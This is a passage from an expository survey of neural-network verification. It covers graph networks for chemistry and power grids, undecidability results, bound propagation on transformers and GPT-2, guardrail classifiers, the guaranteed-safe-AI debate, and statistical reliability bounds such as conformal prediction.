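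But many drugs have more than 17 such atoms. In 2013, Polishchuk, Madzhidov and Varnek extrapolated from GDB-17 to estimate that there are about 10³³ drug-like molecules. An older, often-quoted estimate by Bohacek, McMartin and Guida is 10⁶⁰. The two estimates use different definitions of "drug-like", but a gap of 27 orders of magnitude also shows how loosely the term describes an input domain. Checking even 10³³ molecules would take 3 × 10²¹ years.

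### When only the features change

If the edges stay fixed, message passing is a weighted sum, and a graph network is an ordinary network with an unusual layout. Bound propagation then works much as before. Zügner and Günnemann used it in 2019 for networks that classify scientific papers by the words they contain and the papers they cite. Each yes/no feature recorded whether a paper contained a given word, and the budget limited how many of these entries an attacker could flip. They relaxed both the ReLUs and the yes/no entries to ranges of values, which made the problem convex and quick to solve. Training with these bounds greatly increased robustness and had little effect on accuracy.

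A recent tool, GNNV, also allows for changes to edge features. Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, tested it on two collections of protein graphs. On ENZYMES, which has six classes of enzyme, GNNV proved 45 of 81 graphs robust when each feature could change by 0.005, nine at 0.01 and none at 0.02. On PROTEINS, which has two classes, it still proved 139 of 167 graphs robust at 0.02. The 81 and 167 graphs are presumably the ones the networks classified correctly, since the ENZYMES network had an accuracy of only 67.5%.

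Small continuous changes make sense for quantities that somebody measures. They make little sense for an atom's element, because no atom is 99.5% carbon.

GNNV's main application, electric power grids, suits them better. The nodes are connection points, the edges are transmission lines, and the features include power and line properties. The network predicts voltages, and GNNV tries to prove that each predicted voltage stays within the grid's operating limits. When the power at each node could vary by 1%, GNNV proved this for 72% to 83% of the outputs on three test grids. Letting the line properties also vary by 1% lowered these figures by at most 0.2 percentage points. The largest grid has 118 nodes, but a three-layer network's prediction for a node typically depends on only the 15 to 35 nearest nodes, so each proof involves only part of the grid.

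Like local robustness, this property is easy to state but weak. A network that always predicted the nominal voltage would satisfy it, even while the real grid was failing.

The same group has built GNNV into its general verifier, as Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe in *NNV3*. They run it on ten instances of the smallest grid for each of three kinds of graph network, and call this a feasibility demonstration. Only three of the 16 verification tools they compare handle graph networks, one of them partly.

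### When edges can appear and disappear

Changing the edges is harder because each message becomes a product of two unknowns: whether the edge exists, and what number it carries. Let a be 1 if the edge exists and 0 if not, and let x be the neighbour's number, which lies between l and u. The message z = ax is not linear, but four linear limits describe it exactly:

l·a ≤ z ≤ u·a and x − u(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ x − l(1 − a).

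The first pair forces z to be 0 when a is 0, and the second forces z to equal x when a is 1. A mixed-integer solver, which handles problems that combine yes/no choices with ordinary numbers, can then search for an attack or prove that none exists.

Earlier certificates for edge changes addressed narrower versions of this problem. According to Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, one covers only a particular family of networks and gives looser guarantees when the budget applies to the whole graph, and another allows edges to be removed but not added. Their method handles both additions and removals, and speeds up the solver by using the budget to tighten l and u.

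A budget on changes to the graph can reduce the number of cases a solver must check. Suppose an atom has three neighbours whose messages are at least 0, 2 and 3, and two other atoms could become neighbours with messages of at least −3 and −2. A solver that ignores the budget computes a lower bound of −5 for the sum, which allows for five changes: removing all three neighbours and adding both new ones. If the budget allows only one change, the sum cannot fall below 0 + 2 + 3 − 3 = 2. A ReLU that takes this sum as input is then always active, so the solver does not need to split it into cases.

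Hojny and colleagues tested the idea on ENZYMES and on MUTAG, a set of 188 compounds labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. The attacker could change between 1% and 10% of the edges. The tighter bounds cut the average time on MUTAG from 680 to 196 seconds with an open-source solver, but raised it from 35 to 60 seconds with a faster commercial one. Most of the MUTAG cases had a counterexample, and tight bounds do not help much in finding one.

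Of the 1,589 MUTAG cases in the comparison, only 44, or less than 3%, were judged robust. On ENZYMES 60% were, but each test there checked only whether the attacker could make one particular wrong class, out of five, score higher. The comparison also leaves out cases where the solvers gave contradictory verdicts. Ten budgets for 188 molecules would make 1,880 cases, so about 290 seem to have been excluded for this reason. Hojny and colleagues point out that a verdict of "robust" depends on the solver's numerical tolerances.

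Two exact tools followed in 2025. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents one of them, GNNev, which also handles networks that average their messages or take the largest. GNNev first gives the solver only the last layer, with bounds on the inputs that layer can receive. If no attack exists even in this looser problem, the graph is robust and the search ends. Otherwise, GNNev adds earlier layers one at a time until it reaches the input. It settled most MUTAG cases within seconds when the attacker could delete up to two edges.

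*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) presents RobLight, which uses a quick test instead of a general-purpose solver. RobLight marks every edge that may change as "unknown" and runs the test, which returns "yes", "no" or "don't know". After a "don't know", it picks one unknown edge and tests the graph with and without it. This is branch and bound on edges, and in the worst case the number of branches doubles with every unknown edge. The problem is NP-complete even for a fixed network, so some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable.

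According to the GNNev paper, RobLight outperforms GNNev, and GNNev cannot handle feature changes or produce a certificate for another program to check. Lu and colleagues describe earlier exact verification as limited to very small networks, with about three layers.

### Voting over randomly altered graphs

Randomized smoothing also works on graphs, with random edge changes in place of Gaussian noise. Changing every pair of nodes with the same probability works badly, because most graphs have few edges. A molecule with 30 atoms and 32 bonds has 403 pairs without a bond. Flipping each pair with a probability of 5% would remove one or two bonds and add about 20, so the result would no longer resemble the molecule. In 2020, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann therefore used separate probabilities for adding and deleting edges. They found that accounting for sparsity is often essential to get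 any useful guarantee. The computation needed to turn the network's votes on the randomly changed graphs into a certificate does not grow with the size of the graph.

The simplest version, in which the noise only deletes bonds, shows how such a certificate arises. Let the noise delete each bond with probability q, and let an attacker delete k bonds. With probability qᵏ, the noise would have removed those same bonds anyway, and the noisy copies of the original and altered molecules are then indistinguishable. If a share p of the original's copies receive the label "toxic", the share for the altered molecule is at least

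1 − (1 − p)/qᵏ.

With p = 0.95 and q = 0.6, this stays above one half for up to four deleted bonds. But the network then has to recognise a molecule that has lost about 60% of its bonds and is mostly fragments. With q = 0.1, the same vote doesn't certify even one deletion.

### What no algorithm can decide

All these methods start from one graph and allow a limited number of changes. A global property covers every graph that the network might receive, of any size. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a graph classifier has such a property. This obstacle is stronger than NP-hardness because unlimited time would not remove it.

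Sälzer and Lange's proof starts from a puzzle that Emil Post published in 1946. Each domino in a set has one word on top and one below, and the puzzle is to decide whether some row of these dominoes, with repeats allowed, spells the same text along the top and the bottom. No algorithm can do this for every set, because there is no general way to calculate in advance how long a row to try. Sälzer and Lange show how to write a proposed row as a graph in which each node can check its part of the row using only its neighbours. They then build a network that adds up the errors over all nodes, so its output is 0 exactly when the row is a solution. A verifier that could always tell whether some graph produces an output of 0 would solve Post's puzzle, so no such verifier can exist.

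A limit on the number of nodes makes the question decidable again, because there are finitely many ways to connect the nodes, and for each one the network reduces to an ordinary network that existing methods can verify. Such a limit is natural for drug-like molecules, but the number of graphs within it is still enormous.

Node classifiers can be verified on graphs of any size if there is a limit on the *degree*, the number of neighbours a node can have. A network with three layers cannot distinguish a node in a large graph from the root of a suitable tree that extends three edges outwards. If no atom has more than four neighbours, such a tree has at most 53 nodes, and only 82,251 tree shapes exist. A verifier can turn each shape into an ordinary network and check them one by one. This argument fails if the specification guarantees a node connected to all the others, because the network can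 use that node to check the whole graph. Some designers of chemical networks add such a node to spread information faster.

Later results concern *quantized* networks, which store each number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) shows that quantization makes verification decidable for networks without a readout over the whole graph. "PSPACE-complete" means that the problem is among the hardest a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) shows that with such a readout, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, a class that provably contains harder problems than NP. If the number of nodes is limited, the search for a counterexample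 is only NP-complete.

### Whether a molecule's label should stay the same

It is sensible to require that a network's answer stay the same under small changes when an attacker controls part of the graph. One of GNNev's tests used a network for detecting fraudulent Amazon users, which had username length as one of its features. Changing only that feature, within a range of 1 to 10, altered the network's answer for 29.1% of the users tested. A fraudster can easily choose a different username, so this is a real weakness.

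Molecules are different because a small change to the graph can change the correct label. Ethanol is a liquid at room temperature, but replacing its C–C bond with a second C–O bond, a change of two edges, gives dimethyl ether, which is a gas. Methanol can blind or kill in small amounts, but adding one carbon gives ethanol, which is much less toxic. Drug chemists call two similar molecules an *activity cliff* if their potency at the same biological target differs greatly, often by a factor of ten or a hundred.

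If an activity cliff lies inside a certified region, the network must misclassify at least one of the two molecules, because the certificate guarantees that both get the same label and their true labels differ. Training a network to be more robust could therefore make it less accurate on the molecules that drug chemists care about most. When van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni tested 24 machine learning methods on data for 30 biological targets in 2022, all of them already struggled with activity cliffs.

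The low robustness on MUTAG is hard to interpret for the same reason. Some of the label changes may be correct, and others may involve graphs that no chemist could make. With GNNev, adding or deleting one edge made a network that averages its messages falsely report the property in 12.7% of cases. Liu and colleagues note that such edits easily produce invalid structures.

MUTAG is also the only set of small molecules in these certification experiments. In ENZYMES and PROTEINS, each node represents a whole section of a protein chain, such as a helix. The other tests use citation networks, online reviews and power grids. Hojny and colleagues verified a MUTAG network that had three message-passing layers with 16 numbers per node and was trained on 30% of the 188 compounds. Results for such a small network are weak evidence about the models that chemists use.

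### Properties that suit chemistry better

A network's prediction for a molecule should not depend on the order in which a file lists the atoms. Message-passing networks have this property by design, apart from small rounding differences, because they combine information from atoms using sums, averages or maxima, which are the same in any order. This makes it unnecessary to test every order, which would be infeasible because thirty atoms alone have about 2.7 × 10³² possible orders.

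Designers can obtain invariance to rotation in a similar way. If a network that reads three-dimensional positions uses only the distances between atoms, rotating the molecule cannot change the network's output. But mirror-image molecules have the same distances between atoms and can behave differently. One form of carvone smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. A network that uses only distances must predict the same smell for both, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

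Some molecules also have several correct graphs. For example, chemists can draw the alternating single and double bonds of a benzene ring in two ways, and both drawings represent the same substance. The network must give the same output for every correct graph of a molecule, and checking this takes only one run per graph.

Valence rules, which limit how many bonds an atom can form, are useful for describing the domain. The mixed-integer methods already have a yes/no variable for every possible bond, so "at most four bonds" for a carbon atom is one more linear constraint. Such constraints would remove many impossible counterexamples, but they need to be chosen carefully. For example, allowing nitrogen only three bonds would exclude the compounds in MUTAG, which contain nitro groups, where nitrogen has four bonds and a positive charge.

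Physical bounds on the output are even easier to guarantee. For example, a predicted yield has to lie between 0% and 100%, and a suitable final layer can ensure this without a verifier.

Verification is more useful where chemists know a rule that the network might break. For example, toxicologists treat certain groups of atoms as warning signs that a molecule may cause mutations. One could try to verify that the network flags every molecule of at most 30 atoms that contains such a group. Chernobrovkin and colleagues define a logical language for rules of this type, such as "any power plant serving over a thousand users is classified as essential". Their prototype searches for counterexamples up to a given number of nodes, and its results show that even this limited search is hard.

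## Text inputs as the open-ended case

A rule such as "flag every molecule that contains this group of atoms" gives a verifier something definite to check. A chatbot's developers want harmless answers to whatever people type, but nobody has written that requirement as a formula. There are also far too many possible inputs to list, although the same is true of images.

### Counting prompts

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different prompts of 100 tokens. A computer that checked a trillion prompts a second would need about 10⁴⁵⁰ years to check them all.

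There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and a prompt would need roughly 1,600 tokens to have as many possible versions. Most token sequences are gibberish, just as most images are static. If the number of possible inputs were the only problem, it would be easier to verify a network on short prompts than on small photographs.

Text differs from images more in how a small change affects the correct answer. Replacing one token in a 100-token prompt gives about five million new prompts, and a model that processed 1,000 a second could check them all in under an hour and a half. This would show whether any single replacement changes the model's answer, but often the answer should change. If someone asks whether it is safe to take a painkiller with wine, replacing "wine" with "water" changes the correct reply, while a rewording that shares almost no words with the original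 should get the same reply. There is no agreement about which token changes shouldn't matter, as there is for tiny pixel changes.

### A transformer small enough to check completely

Both difficulties disappear when the vocabulary is tiny and the task has an exact rule. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have *attention* layers that let each position in a text collect information from other positions, in proportions that depend on what those positions contain.

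These transformers had a single attention layer and represented each token with 32 numbers. There are only 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. Each extra token in the sequence would multiply the work by at least 64, so Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs.

The researchers first worked out how the networks find the largest number, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability. The attention a token receives grows about 3.4-fold each time its value goes up by one, so the largest token dominates, and the network then copies whatever it attends to. Because attention mixes tokens in a weighted average, a network that is right on certain simple sequences with at most three different numbers must also be right on many others. One proof checks only these simple sequences. Shorter proofs also replace parts of the network with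 approximations and assume the worst-case error.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Approximate parts of the network as well | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for tightening the bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the part of that accuracy that can be proved shrinks. The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, but it does not rule out errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs.

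The second, shorter proof also scales much better with the length of the sequence. Going from four numbers to ten raises the number of inputs to about 10¹⁸, but the work for this proof grows only about sixfold. Understanding a network can therefore make a huge input domain manageable, at least for a task this simple.

Larger networks pose a problem that Gross and colleagues encountered even at this smaller scale. When they approximated several matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error and proved nothing useful. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. In a model with dozens of layers, errors have many more chances to build up.

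### Why a box of embeddings is not a set of sentences

A verifier that works with ranges of numbers needs a continuous description of text. Language models provide one by first replacing each token with a list of numbers called its *embedding*. Other programs produce a single embedding for a whole sentence.

If the permitted changes are limited to listed synonyms, a sentence with 20 replaceable words and five synonyms for each has 6²⁰ versions, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid listing them by enclosing the embeddings of each word's synonyms in the smallest convex shape that contains them all and letting the word vary anywhere within it. The shapes also contain points that belong to no word, but a proof is still valid because it covers every listed synonym. Researchers have certified small transformer classifiers against synonym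 changes in this general way, a hundred to a thousand times faster than by trying each combination.

A list of synonyms leaves out most of the ways to say something. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) considers laws that would require a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human when a user asks. The required response is clear, but the input domain includes every way of asking. The paper approximates this domain by taking a sentence and several rewordings, computing an embedding for each, and drawing a box around the embeddings.

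Small boxes are easier to verify but contain fewer unseen sentences, so a box around the embeddings of known rewordings may miss most other ways of asking the question. It may also include sentences that mean something else. If two rewordings have the embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), the smallest box around them contains (0, 1), which might belong to an unrelated question. The rewordings can also be wrong. When Casadio and colleagues had a language model rephrase a question about whether the user was talking to a human, it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If the box contains that sentence, a successful proof would guarantee that the network misclassifies it as a question about the network's identity.

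Boxes built around the embeddings of reworded sentences were both easier to verify and better at capturing unseen sentences than boxes of a fixed size around each embedding. Rotating the boxes to fit the data also helped. But a user still cannot inspect a box to see which sentences it contains, because no function turns an arbitrary embedding back into text.

The safeNLP benchmark in the annual competition for verifiers uses boxes of this kind in a 30-dimensional embedding space. Such a box has 2³⁰ corners, more than a billion, but at most 60 sentences have embeddings on its sides, two for each dimension, unless several embeddings share an extreme value. Nearly all the corners therefore combine extremes from different sentences. Each of the 662 counterexamples that Ladner and colleagues report for the best tools is a real failure of the classifier at a point in a box, but none shows that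 a sentence with that embedding exists. The proofs are also limited, because they cover only the small classifier and take the embedding as given.

### How far proofs reach on GPT-2

Verifying a complete language model requires bounding its attention layers. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) explains that this is hard because some attention operations multiply or divide two quantities that can both vary. If x lies between −1 and 1, x times x is never negative, but a method that treats the two factors as independent allows a product of −1.

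Attention weights also have to add up to 1, and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a verifier can use this constraint to tighten its bounds. Suppose three tokens receive weights between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. If each range is considered separately, the first and second weights could both be 0.5. But since the weights add up to 1, with the first at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second can be at most 0.3, so the first token always gets the most attention.

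With this and other refinements, they tested GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. They let every number in every token's embedding change by up to 0.002, and certified for 20 of 50 prompts that no such change alters the most likely next token. The figure rose to 45 when they compared that token with only the 20 leading candidates instead of the full vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The prompts appear to have been only eight tokens long.

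These certificates are not full proofs, because part of the allowance for error comes from sampling rather than a mathematical bound. Zhang and colleagues doubled the sampled estimate for safety. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none.

The region is also tiny. By the paper's calibration, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the region contains no real prompt except the original. Running the model once would show what it does with that prompt. The certificate also shows that the behaviour isn't a numerical accident, which is useful to researchers studying the model's internals, but it doesn't cover any other prompt a user could type.

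Embedding distances vary between models. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) finds that, in a toy text classifier, an embedding change of 0.001 is enough to get from one word to the other in the closest pairs of synonyms. The paper still warns against treating a region of such small changes as a certificate of robustness to word substitutions, partly because the region allows a slight change at every position, while a substitution makes a large change at one.

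Computation time grows quickly with model size. Zhang and colleagues' test of one attention layer took about 22 seconds per prompt on GPT-2 small and about 2,700 seconds on GPT-2 medium, which has roughly three times as many parameters. Memory is another limit, since standard bound propagation programs keep all their matrices on a single processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two methods used to train large models to spread the matrices across several processors.

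### Trying to write down "harmful"

A chatbot's answer is also text, and whether it does harm can depend on who reads it and what they do next. Developers often put a *guardrail classifier* in front of the model to score how harmful each prompt is. This reduces the requirement to a yes/no question, but verification still requires knowing which prompts are harmful.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, used 10,000 toxic examples in place of a definition. They ran them through three classifiers, built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the numbers just before the final step. They drew boxes around these points and asked whether the classifier would flag everything inside. The final step is a weighted sum followed by a function that always increases, so the lowest score lies at one corner of the box. The verifier only has to calculate that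 corner:

z = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

where the limits of the i-th number are lᵢ and uᵢ, its weight is wᵢ, and b is a constant.

Every set of boxes contained a counterexample, for all three classifiers. Kezins and colleagues call these counterexamples "safety holes", but the evidence for that is weak. At the worst corner, hundreds or thousands of numbers are at their least favourable values at once. Perhaps no prompt can produce that combination, and there is no way to check because the corner can't be turned back into a prompt.

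The boxes also define harm poorly. In a trial with held-out examples, a single box for the Llama classifier contained only 23% of the harmful prompts. The box for GPT-2 contained 83%, but its precision was 56%, so many of the prompts inside it were harmless. A classifier that correctly labeled those prompts harmless would violate the property. Verification took almost no computation here, but the result is hard to interpret because the boxes miss harmful prompts and include harmless ones.

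Another idea is to look for signs of harm inside the model. Some researchers train an extra network that re-expresses a language model's internal values as a short list of labelled features, such as one for cultivating a pathogen. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, a slight rewording of the input makes the leading features refer to workplace culture instead. For one layer of GPT-2, even after retraining the extra network, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 leading features survive such changes. They built the set of internal values from sampled rewordings because verifiers cannot yet carry a set of inputs through the whole model.

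Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases. Some of these changes may be harmless, because a sentence can often continue in several ways.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed verifying an AI system's effects instead of its wording. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

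The emergency braking proofs follow this pattern on a small scale, and even their world model, which includes the image generator, is not guaranteed to match reality.

Critics argue that the world model and the specification are the bottleneck. The LessWrong post *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that a proof holds only for the model of the world, and that the most worrying threats involve processes too complex to model well. Proving that a chatbot answers biology questions safely, for example, would require a world model that predicts who reads an answer, what they already know and what they then do in a laboratory.

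Designing systems to be provably safe works when a verifier can handle the output. For example, a general AI could design a five-input aircraft controller, and engineers could verify the controller without proving anything about the AI. The same applies to software with an exact specification. People could then use a very general system safely for some purposes, but this approach doesn't help when the output is advice in plain language.

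### If verification took no time

We can separate the two difficulties by imagining a verifier that instantly answers any precise question about any network. It could determine whether a transformer always finds the largest of 100 numbers, or whether any prompt of up to 100 tokens makes a chatbot reveal a particular password. Both properties are defined exactly, so the only obstacle to verifying them in practice is the size of the domain and the network. A simple output filter would block the password today without a proof about the network.

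The same verifier could not check whether the chatbot ever gives a harmful answer until somebody defined "harmful". We could use a second network that judges answers in place of a definition, and prove that the chatbot never produces an answer the judge rejects. But the proof would not rule out harmful answers that the judge mistakenly allows, so the developers would still have to show that the judge is right.

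A narrow task can still have open-ended inputs. If a lift accepts only 200 fixed typed commands, its designers can verify it by trying them all. If passengers can type whatever they like, the set of possible requests is open-ended, even though the lift still only has to choose a floor. The designers can at least limit what the lift does, for example by preventing it from moving with the doors open, whatever the network outputs.

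## Statistical guarantees where a full proof is out of reach

If passengers can type any request, a lift's designers cannot test them all, but they can test the network on a random sample of real requests. The results give an upper limit on how often the network fails, and this limit does not depend on how many requests are possible. It is weaker than a proof because it allows for rare failures and applies only to requests from the same distribution as the sample.

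### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that the network fails on an input drawn at random from its operating distribution, the mix of inputs it will receive in use. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

If p is ln(1/δ)/n or more, the right-hand side is at most δ, so a network this unreliable would rarely pass every test. After n tests without a failure, we can therefore say with confidence 1 − δ that p is below ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the limit is about 3/n. Showing at this confidence that a network fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs takes 2,995 tests without a failure.

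The input dimension does not appear in the formula because each test contributes only a pass or a fail. The same 2,995 tests are enough for a network with five input values and for one with 150,528.

But the tests must be independent. A video camera records 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but they count for little more than one test because they show nearly the same scene. Developers also cannot keep trying new versions until one passes. If they test 20 versions that each fail on 1 in 1,000 inputs, on average one will pass all 2,995 tests by luck. The trial can continue after a failure, but one failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n and two raise it to 6.3/n. If the developers retrain the network to fix the failure, they must restart the count.

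A statistical limit on the failure rate can hide unsafe behavior, as Bak and Tran's simulations of the ACAS Xu networks show. When altitudes changed, most of their batches of 1.5 million random encounters contained no collisions. A single batch without collisions implies, at 95% confidence, that fewer than one encounter in 500,000 ends in a collision. That limit is correct, since the average was about one in 21 million, but the same networks can steer an aircraft into the path of an intruder coming from behind.

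### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

Engineers commonly require that failures that could destroy an airliner occur at a rate below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, which is 340,000 years for one copy running continuously, or 340 years for a thousand copies.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level. One of two possible shortcuts it examines is the reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers remove faults but still needs too much testing.

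The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the system fails only if the versions fail together. Suppose two versions each fail on one input in 30,000. If they fail independently, both fail on about one input in 900 million, and checking each version takes only 90,000 tests without a failure. But a shared misunderstanding could make both fail in the same one-in-a-million situation, and 90,000 tests would miss it about 91% of the time. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates. The same problem probably affects networks trained on the same data, because they are likely to share gaps in that data.

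In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record tells us about the future. Suppose we begin with no idea of the failure rate and treat every value as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of another s clean hours is

t / (t + s).

A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of getting through the next year. To be 99% sure of one failure-free year, we would need 99 failure-free years first. Stronger evidence beforehand, such as a proof about part of the system, would improve these odds.

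Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the scientifically justifiable levels of reliability "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that such figures still help to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He demonstrates that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but doubts that it will be practical in every such case.

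### How far a car has to drive

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same calculation to automated cars. Traffic in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that automated cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

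Even a car that is safer than human drivers would probably fail this test. If its true death rate were 20% below the human one, we would expect 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles, and the chance of having none would be 9%. Showing a modest improvement therefore requires billions of miles, enough to compare the two death rates statistically.

Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner than fatal ones because they are more common. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and reported fewer injury crashes. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 44 injuries over that distance, which should be enough to detect a large improvement. Deaths are too rare to detect one over the same distance. Even with no deaths, the 95%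 upper confidence limit on the death rate would have been 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate.

The comparison also depends on choosing a fair human benchmark, and it covers only the cities and conditions in which the taxis drove. Fleet operators update their software, which violates the formula's assumption that one fixed system drove all the miles.

### Conformal prediction

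The zero-failure bound tests a fixed requirement, whereas conformal prediction uses random samples to find a range that will contain most outputs. It scores how unusual each output is, for example by its distance from the average output. The engineer calculates this score for m random inputs, called the calibration set, and uses the ℓ-th smallest score, R(ℓ), as the limit.

If a new input comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the sorted list. It is within the limit if it takes one of the first ℓ places, so

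P(new score ≤ R(ℓ)) ≥ ℓ / (m + 1).

With 999 samples and ℓ = 990, the limit holds for a new input at least 99% of the time. This is true for any network and any shape of distribution.

However, this 99% is an average over all the calibration sets we might have drawn, and an unlucky set gives a limit that is too low. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of the documentation for the verifier NNV, therefore gives two figures. *Coverage* is the share of new inputs that stay within the limit, and *confidence* is the probability that the calibration set gives a limit with that coverage.

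If the limit is the largest of the m scores, it falls short of coverage c only when all m scores lie in the lowest fraction c of the distribution, which has probability cᵐ. This is the zero-failure bound again, with p = 1 − c. Using the second-largest score makes the limit less sensitive to a single outlier but requires more samples for the same guarantee. With 8,000 samples, the second-largest score gives 99.9% coverage at 99.7% confidence.

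To turn this into a verification method, we draw the inputs from the property's input set and calculate a region that contains most of the outputs. If the whole region is acceptable, the property holds with the stated coverage and confidence.

### Networks with millions of outputs

A *segmentation network* labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, tree or pedestrian. It produces one score per pixel for each possible label, which can mean millions of outputs. Calculating a separate limit for each output works poorly because the probabilities of exceeding the limits can add up. If 8,294,400 outputs share a total allowance of 1 in 1,000, each can exceed its limit only about once in eight billion draws. Showing that with the zero-failure bound would take about 25 billion samples.

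A single score based on the largest deviation of any output avoids this problem but produces a box. Like the boxes around sentence embeddings, this box includes combinations of output values that never occur, such as very different values for two outputs that are always nearly equal.

In *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) reduce the waste by training a small, simple network to imitate the large one. Before training it, they compress the outputs into a few main directions of variation. A conventional verifier calculates the set of outputs that the small network can produce, and conformal prediction bounds the difference between the two networks. Enlarging the set by that bound gives a region for the large network's outputs. If two outputs are always nearly equal, the region is a narrow diagonal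 strip. In one worked example, 200,000 samples give 99.99% coverage at 99.9999% confidence.

A follow-up by Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, drops the small network because it could not handle changes to so many pixels. The new method instead uses the smallest convex region that contains about 4,000 sampled outputs. It approximates each new output by the nearest point in this region and uses conformal prediction to bound the error. The table shows the sizes it reached, with average running times.

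| Images | Input numbers | Output numbers | Samples | Coverage | Confidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 262,144 | 262,144 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 5.6 min |
| Retinal scans (OCTA-500) | 92,416 | 92,416 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 9.8 min |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 2,073,600 | 8,294,400 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 18.3 min |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 6,291,456 | 2,490,368 | 921 | 99% | 99.7% | 3.5 min |

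The Cityscapes test used the plain box method and a weaker coverage requirement, which helps explain why the largest images took the least time. Each guarantee covers random changes to a single image, so each new image needs its own calibration set.

NNV's probabilistic mode uses conformal prediction. Tumlin and colleagues tried it on TinyYOLO, a network that finds objects in images, with input changes of up to 1/255. They picked three of the benchmark's 72 properties at random, and the tool reported that all three hold, with 99.9% coverage and 99.9% confidence. Each property took 9,230 samples and about two minutes. The confidence applies to each property separately, so across all 72, the chance that at least one calibration set gives less than 99.9% coverage could be as high as 7%.

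These results are easy to mistake for proofs, because NNV's conformal mode uses the same verdict, "UNSAT", as its conventional analysis. Tumlin and colleagues explain that the calculated region may leave out the outputs of some inputs, and that a single conformal step makes the whole result probabilistic. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV already had this mode in the 2025 competition. Its Python successor, n2v, entered the 2026 competition with a conformal mode too. Ladner and colleagues do not list coverage or confidence levels for either tool, and the competition's scoring has no separate category for probabilistic answers.

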